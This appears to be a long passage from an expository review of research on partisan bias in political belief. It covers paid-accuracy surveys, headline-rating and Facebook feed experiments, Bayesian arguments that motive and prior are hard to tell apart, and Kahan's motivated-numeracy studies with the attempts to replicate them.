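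Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran similar experiments with different questions and samples. Paying participants for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. Also paying them for admitting that they didn't know narrowed it further.

### Were they pretending, or not trying?

A gap that narrows when people are offered money for correct answers can mean that they had been insincere, or that they had answered lazily and the money made them think harder.

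Prior and colleagues found some support for the first reading. Payment and the appeal reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference to those who knew little. This makes sense if people were hiding the truth, which they could do only if they knew it. It also helps explain why well-informed Americans had seemed more biased about the economy than badly informed ones. That difference disappeared among people who got the money or the appeal.

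The appeal's results fit the second reading better. If the appeal had led people to reveal facts they were holding back, they should have given more right answers. The share of right answers hardly changed, from 33.2% to 33.5%, while congenial mistakes fell by about three points and uncongenial mistakes rose by about three. Some people seem to have noticed that their guess flattered their party and guessed the other way, though differences this small may be due to chance. The payments for "don't know" also support the second reading, because they suggest that many partisan answers come from people who know they are guessing.

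If Anna was pretending, her paid answer is her real belief and the survey made her look more misinformed than she is. If the money made her think, her unpaid answer is probably closer to what she believes on an ordinary day.

Payment may also hide sincere disagreement. Someone convinced that the government fakes its unemployment figures can still enter the official figure and take the money. Paying for answers that nobody yet knows at least stops people from looking them up. The political scientist Graham did this with economic questions after a Trump election win, and PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that he found no evidence of expressive responding.

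### Where payment did little

Experiments on more heated subjects have also found that people pretend less about what they believe. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, asked people whether statements such as "Millions of illegal votes were cast in the 2016 presidential election" were true. Before each answer, people chose one of five news articles on the subject to read. The researchers offered some of them 50 cents for each correct answer, which narrowed the gap between the parties' answers only modestly.

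They report a similar survey about COVID-19, run in July 2020, in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*. They asked 1,447 Democrats and Republicans questions such as whether the virus came from a Chinese laboratory and whether scientists generally agreed that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, could treat it. Without payment, the two parties' accuracy differed by an average of 29 percentage points. Offering 25 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by one point, which could be chance, and offering $1 raised it by three.

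On other subjects, including climate change and crime by immigrants, the gap was 32 points. The smaller payment raised accuracy by five points and the larger by four. Even if the whole five-point gain had come from whichever party was more often wrong, it would have closed only about a third of the gap.

The topics of the questions may explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Many people have never thought about the size of the federal debt and have to guess, but they have probably heard their own side's claims about voter fraud dozens of times. Peterson and Iyengar's participants had also just read an article, often one from their own side, and the partisan articles sometimes left out the fact in question, so a person who wanted the dollar could still get the answer wrong. The payments may have been too small to overcome loyalty, although if so, the $1 offer should have worked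 noticeably better than the 25-cent one on every topic.

Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, used several methods to discourage expressive answers among Republicans on whether Barack Obama was a Muslim, and concluded that such answers were not very common. Across 242 survey questions, treatments of this kind shrink the measured gap between the parties by about a quarter on average. So Americans do exaggerate in surveys, but most of the gap usually remains when researchers try to remove the exaggeration.

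*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to headlines in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Small payments for judging headlines correctly reduced partisan bias by about 30%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting true headlines that favoured the other party, which fits the earlier evidence that partisan bias is largely undue doubt. Paying people to identify headlines that their political allies would like made them worse at telling true from false. Thinking about an audience may therefore affect what people believe as well as what they share.

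### False but congenial, or true but uncongenial

Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, argue that a headline's politics affects belief more than its truth does. They studied 1,808 American adults in 2020, looking for patterns in the first 632 people's answers and then testing their predictions on the other 1,176. Most participants saw 16 headlines. Eight were about Donald Trump, four flattering and four not, and each group of four had two real headlines and two that the researchers had invented. The other eight were not political and helped disguise the study's purpose. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely each story was to be true and how likely they were to share it with friends or family. Later they wrote down as many headlines as they could remember.

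Schwalbe and colleagues report these differences in average ratings for the second sample:

| Comparison | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial headlines minus uncongenial ones | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| True headlines minus false ones | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| False congenial headlines minus true uncongenial ones | 0.65 | 0.48 |

People gave higher ratings to invented stories that suited their politics than to real ones that didn't, a pattern the researchers call "concordance-over-truth" bias. For belief, the bias was equally strong among Trump's supporters and opponents in this sample. As in Gawronski and colleagues' experiments, whether a story was true affected people's willingness to share it less than their belief in it.

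The results for memory were different. In the first sample, people recalled more of the false Trump headlines (an average of 1.05 out of four) than of the true ones (0.58 out of four), perhaps because the false ones were odder. They recalled congenial and uncongenial headlines about equally often (0.84 and 0.79). Older research also found only weak evidence for biased memory.

Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* cites a 2021 review in which truth affected belief more than four times as much as politics did. Geoffrey Cohen, the new study's senior researcher, says his team got a different result because it invented its own false headlines, left out the names of the news outlets and gave participants a cover story.

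The weight people give to politics relative to truth probably depends heavily on which invented headlines the researchers used. Some were outlandish, such as one about Trump attending a Halloween orgy dressed as the Pope, and others were believable. In the first sample, people rated true headlines only 0.14 points above the believable inventions, but 0.84 points above the outlandish ones. By a rough calculation, politics would have counted about eight times as much as truth if the researchers had used only the believable inventions, and barely more than truth if they had used only the outlandish ones. No single ratio can therefore describe how much Americans care about truth.

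These participants were also not paid for accuracy, so some of the 1.17 may reflect support for their side rather than belief. If payment had reduced it by 30%, as it did for Rathje and colleagues, it would still have been about 0.8, compared with 0.51 for truth. Payment would probably have raised the figure for truth too, but politics could easily still have had the larger effect on these headlines, which were all about a president few Americans feel neutral about.

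### What people choose to read

In most headline experiments, researchers decide what people see, but outside the laboratory people choose for themselves. **Selective exposure** is the tendency to choose news that agrees with one's views. Peterson and Iyengar designed a menu of five articles to measure it. In the COVID-19 survey, Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to pick the right-leaning source and 23 points less likely to pick a mainstream one. Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to pick a health expert.

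Paying people for correct answers did not noticeably change which news source they chose in either survey. Anyone who wanted the money and thought their favourite outlet unreliable had good reason to pick another, so those who stayed with their side's outlet presumably expected it to be accurate.

Dolan (2020) reports in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that 855 of the 2,700 people in the first survey let the researchers track their web browsing. What they read at home had the same slant as what they had chosen in the survey.

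*Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption*, by Peterson, Goel and Iyengar, tracked the web browsing of a national sample during the 2016 presidential campaign. Democrats and Republicans were two to three times more isolated from each other's news than earlier studies had estimated, and more so for election news than for other news. The researchers still describe the isolation as modest. Most of the sites people visited differed little in slant, and people who favoured outlets that matched their politics did not change their opinions of the candidates over the campaign.

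PsyPost's *Exposure to partisan news is not associated with polarization, study finds* describes a similar result from two groups of Americans, based on twelve months of browsing data and more than 37 million site visits. Both studies measured political attitudes, and a person may pick up a false story from a site she agrees with without liking her candidate any more.

### Changing the feed

Browsing records can't show how people are affected by news that fits their views, because people with firm views seek it out in the first place. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) got around this with an experiment that changed what people saw on Facebook during the 2020 election. They worked with Meta, Facebook's owner.

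Among all active adult Facebook users in the United States, the typical user got about half of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15% from sources with opposing political views. Political information and news made up only a small part of what users saw.

The experiment involved 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December, Facebook showed a randomly chosen group fewer posts from like-minded sources. Such posts made up about 36% of what this group saw, compared with about 54% for the other participants. The group also saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language.

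The researchers then compared the two groups' survey answers on eight outcomes they had chosen in advance, including dislike of the other party, opinions of the candidates, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. They found no measurable effect on any of them and could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. That is a small fraction of the gap in scepticism that Pfänder and Altay found between uncongenial and congenial news.

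A moderate cut in like-minded posts, on one platform and for three months, therefore does very little to correct false beliefs, though such posts may still have helped create them. The people in the experiment had already had years to form their opinions, still saw plenty of posts from their own side, and could hear about the election from television, friends and other websites. Models of echo chambers usually describe opinions that shift over many rounds of contact, which may take longer than three months.

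The experiment also provides little evidence about how people interpret the posts they see. If Anna had been in the group with the altered feed, she would have seen more posts from Paul's side, but she might have dismissed them to protect her views or because she didn't trust the people posting them.

### Beliefs that people act on

Even a sincere answer doesn't show that a belief affects what a person does. Some of the best evidence that partisan beliefs can affect behavior comes from consumer spending. Prior and colleagues cite research showing that, after an American election, supporters of the winning party become more optimistic about the economy and plan to spend more. Consumption then rises in areas where many of them live. People who spend their own money because of a belief have more at stake than a survey respondent who could win two dollars. But this belief is optimism about the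 future, which may be reasonable if one's party has good policies, and it is very different from believing that a court has removed the president.

None of these studies followed people from seeing a false story to acting on it. Payments show what people will bet a small sum on, but the offer of money may change how hard they think. Headline ratings capture first impressions, but they prompt people to consider whether a story is true, which a Facebook feed doesn't do. Browsing records cover real behaviour over months, but they don't show whether people believed the pages they visited. The Facebook experiment changed people's real online environment but relied on surveys to measure their beliefs.

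Even if people don't believe the false claims they endorse, that might not be reassuring. Prior and colleagues call their results "good news for democracy", because people who know the facts can be brought to admit them. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) questions both how common insincere answers are and whether they would be good news. If Anna knows that the court story is false and posts it anyway to annoy Republicans, her friends can't tell that she doesn't believe it.

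## Is the bias a wish to believe, or a difference in what people already know?

Anna may sincerely believe the court story because she wants it to be true, or because it fits what she already thinks about Trump. Either way, she would accept stories that suit the Democrats more easily than stories that don't, as people did in the headline experiments. Psychologists long treated this pattern as evidence of a wish to believe. Many researchers now think it can't show which explanation is right, and a few have designed experiments that might.

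### Same evidence, opposite conclusions

In the best-known experiment, published in 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people for their views on capital punishment and then gave them the results of two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each thought the study that agreed with them was better research. Both groups then said they held their original view more strongly than before, although they had read the same evidence.

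Taber and Lodge reported similar favouritism towards political arguments people already agreed with in 2006, and they thought feelings triggered it. In their account, an unwelcome argument annoys people before they have thought about it, and they then look for reasons to reject it.

People very reliably give higher ratings to arguments they already agree with, but their views do not harden as reliably. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students in San Diego read short arguments about issues such as animal testing, assisted suicide and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments in favour on one issue, six against on another, and three of each on a third. The students rated arguments higher when they already agreed with them. But their opinions moved towards whichever side they had read, and on average changed little after a mixture of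 arguments. Students with strong convictions hardly changed their opinions.

### Why an unbiased reader might do the same

It can be sensible to rate evidence as stronger when it agrees with what you already believe. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, repeat an example from the political scientists Gerber and Green. A manager suspects that an employee is bad at his job. She reviews his work, talks to a dozen of his co-workers, and concludes that he is. Then one last co-worker tells her that he is very capable. She will probably decide that this co-worker is a poor judge, or happened to see him on a good day. She has no wish to think badly of the employee, but she already has a lot of evidence about him, and she can use it to judge how reliable the latest report is.

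The same reasoning applies to the two death penalty studies. Suppose that half of all such studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are worthless and might as well toss a coin. One reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime, another thinks there is only a 10% chance that it does, and neither cares what the answer is. Bayes' rule gives the chance that each should assign to each study being sound:

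| Reader | Chance that the "deters" study is sound | Chance that the "doesn't deter" study is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that it deters | 64% | 17% |
| 10% sure that it deters | 17% | 64% |

These two readers began with the same opinion of studies in general and disagree about these two studies only because they disagree about the death penalty. The "deters" study alone should still raise the first reader's confidence that the death penalty deters from 90% to 96% and the second's from 10% to 25%, and after reading both studies each should be back where they started. So readers like these would show the favouritism in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment but not the hardening of views, which is roughly how Bardolph and Coulson's students behaved. Readers who also disagree about which sources to trust can move apart without any bias, so even the hardening isn't proof of a motive.

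Koehler made a formal argument of this kind in 1993 about how scientists judge evidence. Tappin and Gadsby also object to the design of the experiments. In a typical one, researchers randomly assign participants to read that gun control reduces crime or that it doesn't, then compare how Democrats and Republicans rate the evidence. A Democrat arrives with both a wish for gun control to work and a belief that it does, and the experiment can't separate the two because researchers randomize only the evidence, not the motive. Tappin made the same objection in 2020 with Pennycook and Rand.

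Differences in people's trust in sources cause a similar problem. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, consider an American who dismisses a scientific report on climate change. He may dismiss it because it contradicts what he wants to believe, or because he sincerely thinks climate scientists have an agenda. In the second case he wants the right answer but doesn't trust the report to provide it. Researchers who trust scientists can easily mistake his distrust for motivated reasoning.

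Distrust might even explain the result of Kahan's geoengineering experiment, in which reading about a technological fix made pro-market people more receptive to the evidence for climate change. If they suspected climate scientists of wanting more regulation, an article about a solution without regulation might have eased that suspicion and given them an honest reason to take the evidence more seriously.

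Druckman and McGrath call this difficulty the "observational equivalence problem", meaning that two explanations predict the same data, so the data can't show which is correct. The problem matters in practice because the explanations call for different remedies. A person who distrusts scientists may listen to somebody she does trust, such as a religious leader. A new messenger may not help a person who is defending a conclusion, and getting her to care more about being right may work better.

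### Every biased reader has an unbiased double

The political scientist Andrew Little generalized the problem in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. He uses a natural model of a person who wants both to be right and to reach a particular conclusion. In this model, there is always a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no preferred conclusion who would hold exactly the same beliefs after any evidence.

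The simplest case shows why. Suppose that a wish adds one more multiplier, W, to Bayes' rule. W is above 1 if a person wants the claim to be true, below 1 if she wants it to be false, and exactly 1 if she doesn't care:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × W

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so this is the same as

posterior odds = (prior odds × W) × likelihood ratio

The second line describes an unbiased person whose prior odds are W times as high. Suppose that everything Anna has read gives the court story odds of 1 to 1, but her wish to see Trump removed multiplies those odds by 4. Ruth has no feelings about Trump, but she has read different things, which give the story odds of 4 to 1. Both now read several corrections, each of which is four times as likely to appear if the story is false.

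| Corrections read | Anna (evidence × wish) | Ruth (evidence only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 4 = 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| One | 1/4 × 4 = 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Two | 1/16 × 4 = 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

They agree at every step, so no series of corrections will show which of them has the wish. Asking Anna for her opinion before the experiment won't help either. She will say 4 to 1, as Ruth does, because her wish has already affected the answer.

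Anna's wish might instead lead her to give each correction only half the weight it deserves. An unbiased reader who thinks fact-checkers are less reliable would respond the same way. A researcher could tell the two apart only by knowing how much weight the corrections deserve, and for most real news nobody knows that.

Little's result means that researchers can't detect a motive just by comparing how Democrats and Republicans, or people with different opinions, respond to the same information. This applies to the classic experiments and to the gap between thresholds in the headline experiments. It also means that showing an unbiased person could have produced the data doesn't show that the participants were unbiased, because an unbiased person could always have produced it.

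Wishes may still affect belief and cause harm, but the result suggests a limit to the harm. If a wish multiplies a person's odds only once, enough good evidence will outweigh it, as two corrections did for Anna. Researchers can still test whether wishes affect belief by changing the motive while keeping the evidence the same, or by using evidence whose proper weight they know.

Druckman and McGrath describe an early attempt by Bolsen and other researchers to change people's motives. The researchers gave Americans information about a 2007 energy law and told some of them that Democrats or Republicans supported it. Some participants expected to have to justify their party allegiance, and others their opinion of the law. Those who expected to justify their opinion ignored the endorsements and judged the law on the information. Participants who did not expect this supported the law if their own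 party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. Changing people's goal therefore changed how they used the endorsements. But as Druckman and McGrath point out, people who expect to defend their party may simply be showing support for it in their answers, rather than saying what they think of the law.

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only an experiment that changes people's motives can separate the wish to believe from the effect of what people already know, and that none had yet changed motives without also changing something else. Three recent sets of experiments have come closer, but their results do not all agree.

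### A message with nothing to learn from it

Earlier experiments comparing how people learn from good and bad news gave mixed results, partly because participants learn too little from news of any kind, which makes a small bias hard to see. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by sending people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing.

In one question, Thaler reminded people that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the 2016 figure. Suppose Paul, a Republican, takes part. He gives 60 as his median guess, meaning he thinks the right answer is equally likely to be above or below it. The computer then randomly picks either True News, a source that is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, without telling Paul which. He reads the message "The answer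 is greater than your previous guess of 60" and says how likely it is that it came from True News.

The figure is above 60 if the message came from True News and below 60 if it came from Fake News. Paul has just said that these are equally likely, so he can't learn anything about the source from the message. The same would be true if it had said "less than". But a Republican may like the idea that crime rose under Obama, and if that affects his judgement, he will trust "greater than" more than "less than".

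Thaler's equation is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with one extra term for the motive:

log odds of True News = log prior odds + log [P(message | True News) / P(message | Fake News)] + φ × [m(True) − m(Fake)]

Here m(True) is how attractive Paul finds the possibility that the message came from True News and is therefore right, and m(Fake) is how attractive he finds the possibility that it came from Fake News and is therefore wrong. The number φ, which Thaler calls susceptibility, is how strongly these attractions sway him, and it is 0 for an unbiased person. The second term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Because Paul chose the median, both probabilities are one half, so the ratio is 1 and the term is 0. Only the motive term can then explain any difference in how much he trusts the two possible messages.

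This method avoids the problem raised by Little's result. In the court story, Anna's wish could be mistaken for a higher prior. But Paul's guess of 60 already reflects his prior about crime, however extreme that prior is, and his prior about the source is the same whichever message he gets. The method also rules out ordinary confirmation bias, because a person who gives his prior too much or too little weight will do so equally for both messages.

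Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with about 1,000 Americans recruited online, and paid bonuses for accuracy. The nine political topics included crime, guns, climate change and racial discrimination. On average, people thought a message favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to be True News than a message favouring the other party. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was between trust in the two kinds of political message. A second experiment a year later produced the same result.

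People also trusted Fake News about six points more than True News on the political topics, which follows from the design. The 2016 figure was 53, so Paul's guess of 60 was too high, and he would always get "less than" from True News and "greater than" from Fake News. People who guess too high tend to be those who want the figure to be high, so the false message is the one they want to hear.

Half the participants could change their guess after reading the message. They moved further towards their party's side than away from it, even though the messages contained no information. Thaler takes this as evidence that they were sincere, because an unbiased person who only wanted to support her party would have given a party-friendly guess at the start and had no reason to move it further.

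The weak point is the first guess. Suppose Paul says 60 but, on reflection, thinks there is a 55% chance that the answer is higher. He should then think a "greater than" message is 55% likely to be True News and a "less than" message only 45% likely. This ten-point gap is about what Thaler found, and it involves no bias. A small error in first guesses could therefore produce his result, though nearly everyone would have to make it in the same direction, by giving a first guess less favourable to their party than their considered view. Thaler admits that this possibility is hard to exclude. He found that people spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome messages, so they don't seem to have thought harder about one kind. It also isn't obvious why people would make such an error about guns and climate change but not about latitude.

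The bias is real but small. The average rating across all the political messages was 57%, so people must have rated congenial messages at about 62% and uncongenial ones at about 53%. By a rough calculation, the wish to believe had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1. The correction in Anna's example had a ratio of 1 to 4, so a wish of that size would offset very little of it.

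### Team Spain and Team Greece

Thaler's participants were real partisans, and partisanship involves more than party loyalty. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* points out that in the United States, party loyalty and political values are so closely linked that researchers can hardly tell which one a person is defending. Democrats and Republicans also know different things. Researchers can remove these confounds by assigning people to a group that is new to them.

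Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, ran two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants took a sham personality test, like those that circulate online, and were told that they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The assignment was random. They then judged whether statements about the two countries were true. One statement favouring Spain, for example, was that it had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

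People set a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their new team than for those that favoured the other one. Because the researchers had assigned the teams at random, the two groups knew the same amount about Spain and Greece on average, so differences in knowledge could not have caused the gap. The researchers had also controlled the motive themselves, as Tappin and Gadsby had called for. Gawronski's laboratory had found the same kind of partisan bias with real headlines.

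The experiments show that belonging to a group can by itself shift a person's threshold, but not how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from belonging. Real partisans care far more about their party than participants do about Team Spain, so identity may have a larger effect in politics. But real partisans also differ in what they know, and assigning teams at random removes that difference without measuring how large it usually is.

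There is also some doubt about whether the teams changed what people believed. Someone who has just learned that she is on Team Spain may enjoy taking its side without quite believing the statements, as people do at a pub quiz. The researchers call the motive "identity protection", but the term fits these teams loosely, because doubting Spain's record of Nobel Prizes would not have put anyone's friendships at risk. The bias seems to need only a much weaker motive, perhaps just the pleasure of thinking well of one's own side.

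### Changing the order

Little and the economist Salvatore Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a test that used the kind of political information people actually meet. The test relies on Bayes' rule, which updates beliefs by multiplication. Because multiplication gives the same answer in any order, an unbiased person who learns two things should end up with the same belief whichever she learns first.

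A motive can break this rule. Suppose Anna reads an argument against a new law and then learns that Democrats support the law. By then she has already taken the argument in. If she learns about their support first, she may skim the argument or forget it. Her information, her prior and her trust in the sources are the same in both cases, so a different final opinion would point to biased processing.

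Little and Nunnari's first study used six proposals that American states had recently voted on. One was Colorado's Proposition 131 of 2024, which would have introduced ranked-choice voting. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents or the reverse. The 1,500 participants said how likely they would be to vote for the proposal. They then saw the endorsements and one short reason for or against it, in random order, and answered again.

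People rated reasons that agreed with their first opinion about ten points higher on a 100-point scale. Their support for a policy rose by about 12 points when their own party's politicians backed it instead of the other party's, more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour instead of one against. Earlier researchers would have counted these results as evidence of motivated reasoning, but an unbiased person who thinks her party usually backs good policies would behave the same way.

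The order in which people saw the endorsements and the reasons made no detectable difference. If partisans had filtered the reasons, the endorsements should have had more effect when people saw them first. Their effect was instead 0.8 points smaller, a difference well within chance, and the data rule out an increase of much more than one point. Seeing the endorsements first also did not improve people's memory for reasons that agreed with their party's position.

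This is good evidence against a strong filter and weaker evidence against a mild one. Suppose that people who knew their party's position gave uncongenial reasons only half their proper force, as Anna did when she told herself that fact-checkers protect the powerful. Since the reasons moved people by only about five points, a rough calculation gives an order effect of about 1.3 points, just outside the range consistent with the data. A filter that removed a quarter of their force would have been too small to detect. The method also can't detect a wish that only raises people's prior belief, because such a wish doesn't change how they treat later evidence. Little and Nunnari accept this and think that almost no experiment could detect such a wish.

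In the second study, another 1,500 people were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a bonus if the researchers found it persuasive. No political party was mentioned. Everyone read four short pieces of information about the proposal, but some learned which side they would argue before reading and others only afterwards.

This time it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing for the proposal ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people arguing against. Among those who knew it from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. About half of the extra gap appeared during reading, before they started writing. People who knew their side from the start also made more use of the points that supported it when they wrote their arguments, though they remembered those points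 hardly any better.

These people may not have wanted to believe anything. A person preparing to argue a case has a good reason to notice useful points and pass over the rest, as a lawyer does when reading a file. Her opinion may then shift because she forgets how one-sided her reading has been. On this interpretation, the bias comes from the task and doesn't require a wish for the proposal to be good.

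### Why the results differ

In their experiments, Thaler asked people how much they trusted a message, Hubeny and colleagues asked whether a statement was true, and Little and Nunnari asked how people would vote. Voting is the least like judging a headline of the three, because it depends on values as well as facts.

Thaler's messages were highly artificial. Little and Nunnari object that real news sources are not always right or always wrong, and do not tell people whether the truth lies above or below their own guess. This artificiality makes the test clean, but it also means that Paul has to give an answer with no facts to guide him, so even a slight preference can tip him. Most real stories offer at least some clue, such as whether a court in Pennsylvania could plausibly remove a president. Thaler writes that information limits the distortion, and that people given precise enough evidence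 would move closer together.

The topics may explain more of the difference. Thaler chose questions on which the parties have fought for years, and every message supported one side. Each statement in the team experiments made one team look good. Ranked-choice voting doesn't make either party look good or bad, and few people would mind if their party turned out to be wrong about it. Kahan links identity-protective cognition to positions that have become marks of group loyalty, so he would probably have expected little of it here. Little and Nunnari concede that their proposals were fairly neutral. They could hardly have used abortion instead, because they needed supporters and opponents from both parties, and most people already know where the parties stand on it.

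The difference between judging and arguing may matter most outside the laboratory. People who scroll past a headline only judge it, and Little and Nunnari found no sign of a partisan filter in that situation. People who post it with a comment, or answer somebody who has called it false, have taken a side and have to argue for it. If the second study is a guide, that could bias how they read whatever comes next. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, may be more prone to this bias than the voters whom researchers usually study. They suggest having people argue against their own beliefs as a remedy.

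## Are better reasoners less biased or more?

People who argue well should be good at the one-sided reading that Little and Nunnari saw in their second study, which might make them the most biased readers. The inattention account instead predicts that people who habitually stop to think will believe fewer false stories, whichever party the stories favour.

Kahan accepts that skilled reasoners do better on most questions. But he thinks that when the answer to a factual question has become a mark of group loyalty, they use their skill to defend their group's position. If he is right, the best reasoners in the two parties should disagree more on those questions than less skilled members do.

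Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, not biased* supports the first prediction. Across two studies, 3,446 people rated headlines and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. High scorers were better at telling real headlines from invented ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. They were more doubtful than low scorers about implausible headlines and more accepting of plausible ones, whichever party a headline favoured.

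American opinion surveys seem to support Kahan. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) note in *Bayesian or biased?* that Democrats and Republicans with more education, scientific knowledge or mathematical skill tend to disagree with each other more than other partisans do on subjects including climate change, fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. But educated partisans may also hear more from their own side, so the surveys can't show that skill causes the disagreement.

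Kahan therefore turned to experiments. In one, partisans took the reflection test and then judged how well it measures open-minded thinking. He told some of them that people who believe in climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. Partisans rated the test as a better measure when told that their own side scored higher, and this bias was strongest among the people with the highest scores.

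### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) report the best-known experiment in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They asked 1,111 American adults to read a small table of results from an imaginary trial in which some patients with a rash used a skin cream for two weeks and others didn't.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
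| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. Most people decide that the cream works because they compare the 223 users who got better with either the 75 users who got worse or the 107 people who got better without it.

People did better without the cream. Of the 298 people who used it, 75% (223) got better, compared with 84% (107) of the 128 who didn't. The first comparison leaves out the people who didn't use the cream, many of whom also recovered, and the second doesn't account for the difference in group size. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

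A second group of participants saw the same numbers with the headings swapped, so that 223 users got worse and 75 got better. In this version the cream helps, since 25% of users got better compared with 16% of non-users, but it looks harmful at a glance because more users got worse than better.

The other two groups saw the same numbers in a table about crime. The rows were cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that hadn't, and the columns were cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. Again the researchers swapped the headings for one group, so one version supported the ban and the other counted against it. Each person saw only one of the four tables.

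Participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and scored 3.7 out of 9 on average. Overall, 59% misread the table. In the skin-cream version, numeracy made a large difference and politics made none. About 75% of those who scored seven or more read the table correctly, but even among those who scored four or more, fewer than half did.

On the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer was congenial. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare a person who got seven numeracy questions right with one who got three. The figures show how many percentage points the better score added to the chance of reading the gun table correctly:

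| | Correct answer suits their side | Correct answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republican | 21 | 3 |

Suppose Anna and Paul are both good with numbers and see the version in which the 223 stands for cities that banned concealed guns and saw crime fall. At first glance, the ban seems to work. Anna likes that answer and stops there. Paul dislikes it, so he works out the percentages and finds that crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban. If the headings were swapped, Anna would do the arithmetic and Paul would stop early.

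A less numerate Paul would dislike the first impression just as much but wouldn't work out that it was wrong. So when the correct answer suited one side, numerate people on that side were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than numerate people on the other side. Among less numerate people the gap was 25 points. People can't simply have been giving their party's answer without looking at the table. Anyone can do that, so the less numerate would have done as well as the numerate when the correct answer suited them.

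The evidence for Kahan's prediction is the difference between those two gaps, an imprecise estimate of 20 points, give or take 16. Numeracy only started to matter near the top of the scale, and by a rough calculation the top tenth of scorers included about 14 people for each combination of party and gun table.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that if skilled reasoners are the most divided, disputes over gun laws or climate change don't come from poor understanding, so neither better science teaching nor leaving such questions to experts will do much to calm them. The only cure, they argue, is to stop questions of fact from becoming signs of group loyalty in the first place. They add that this happens to few facts, and that Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

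### Attempts to repeat it

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave each of a small group of students several such tables. They found that politics biased the answers but didn't bias numerate people more, and they report in their abstract that they failed to replicate Kahan's effect.

Kahan objected by email, and a statistics blog published the exchange as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He argued that the study had too few people, with too little variety in their politics and numeracy, to test his result. Ballarini agreed that these differences probably explained their results. Sloman conceded that the sample was small but stood by the report, because each student had done more tasks and the effects were systematic.

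Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website, explains why the extra tasks don't help much. The tasks show more precisely how one person handles different tables, but Kahan's claim is about differences between people. The study started with 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative, or at most one person. Kahan was right that such a sample provides almost no evidence about how numerate conservatives reason.

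In a larger study, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) asked 746 people, most of them British, to interpret a table about whether stricter entry rules for immigrants reduced radicalisation. People's political values affected whether they read the table correctly, but the effect was no stronger among more numerate people. However, the researchers could afford fewer than half of the 1,600 participants they had planned for. Everyone also spent ten minutes researching the topic beforehand, which may have changed how they reasoned. The numeracy test was easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it may not have picked out the exceptionally numerate people on whom Kahan's result depends.

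*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) reports that even the usual political bias was absent when 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine. They read the tables equally well whichever side the correct answer favored.

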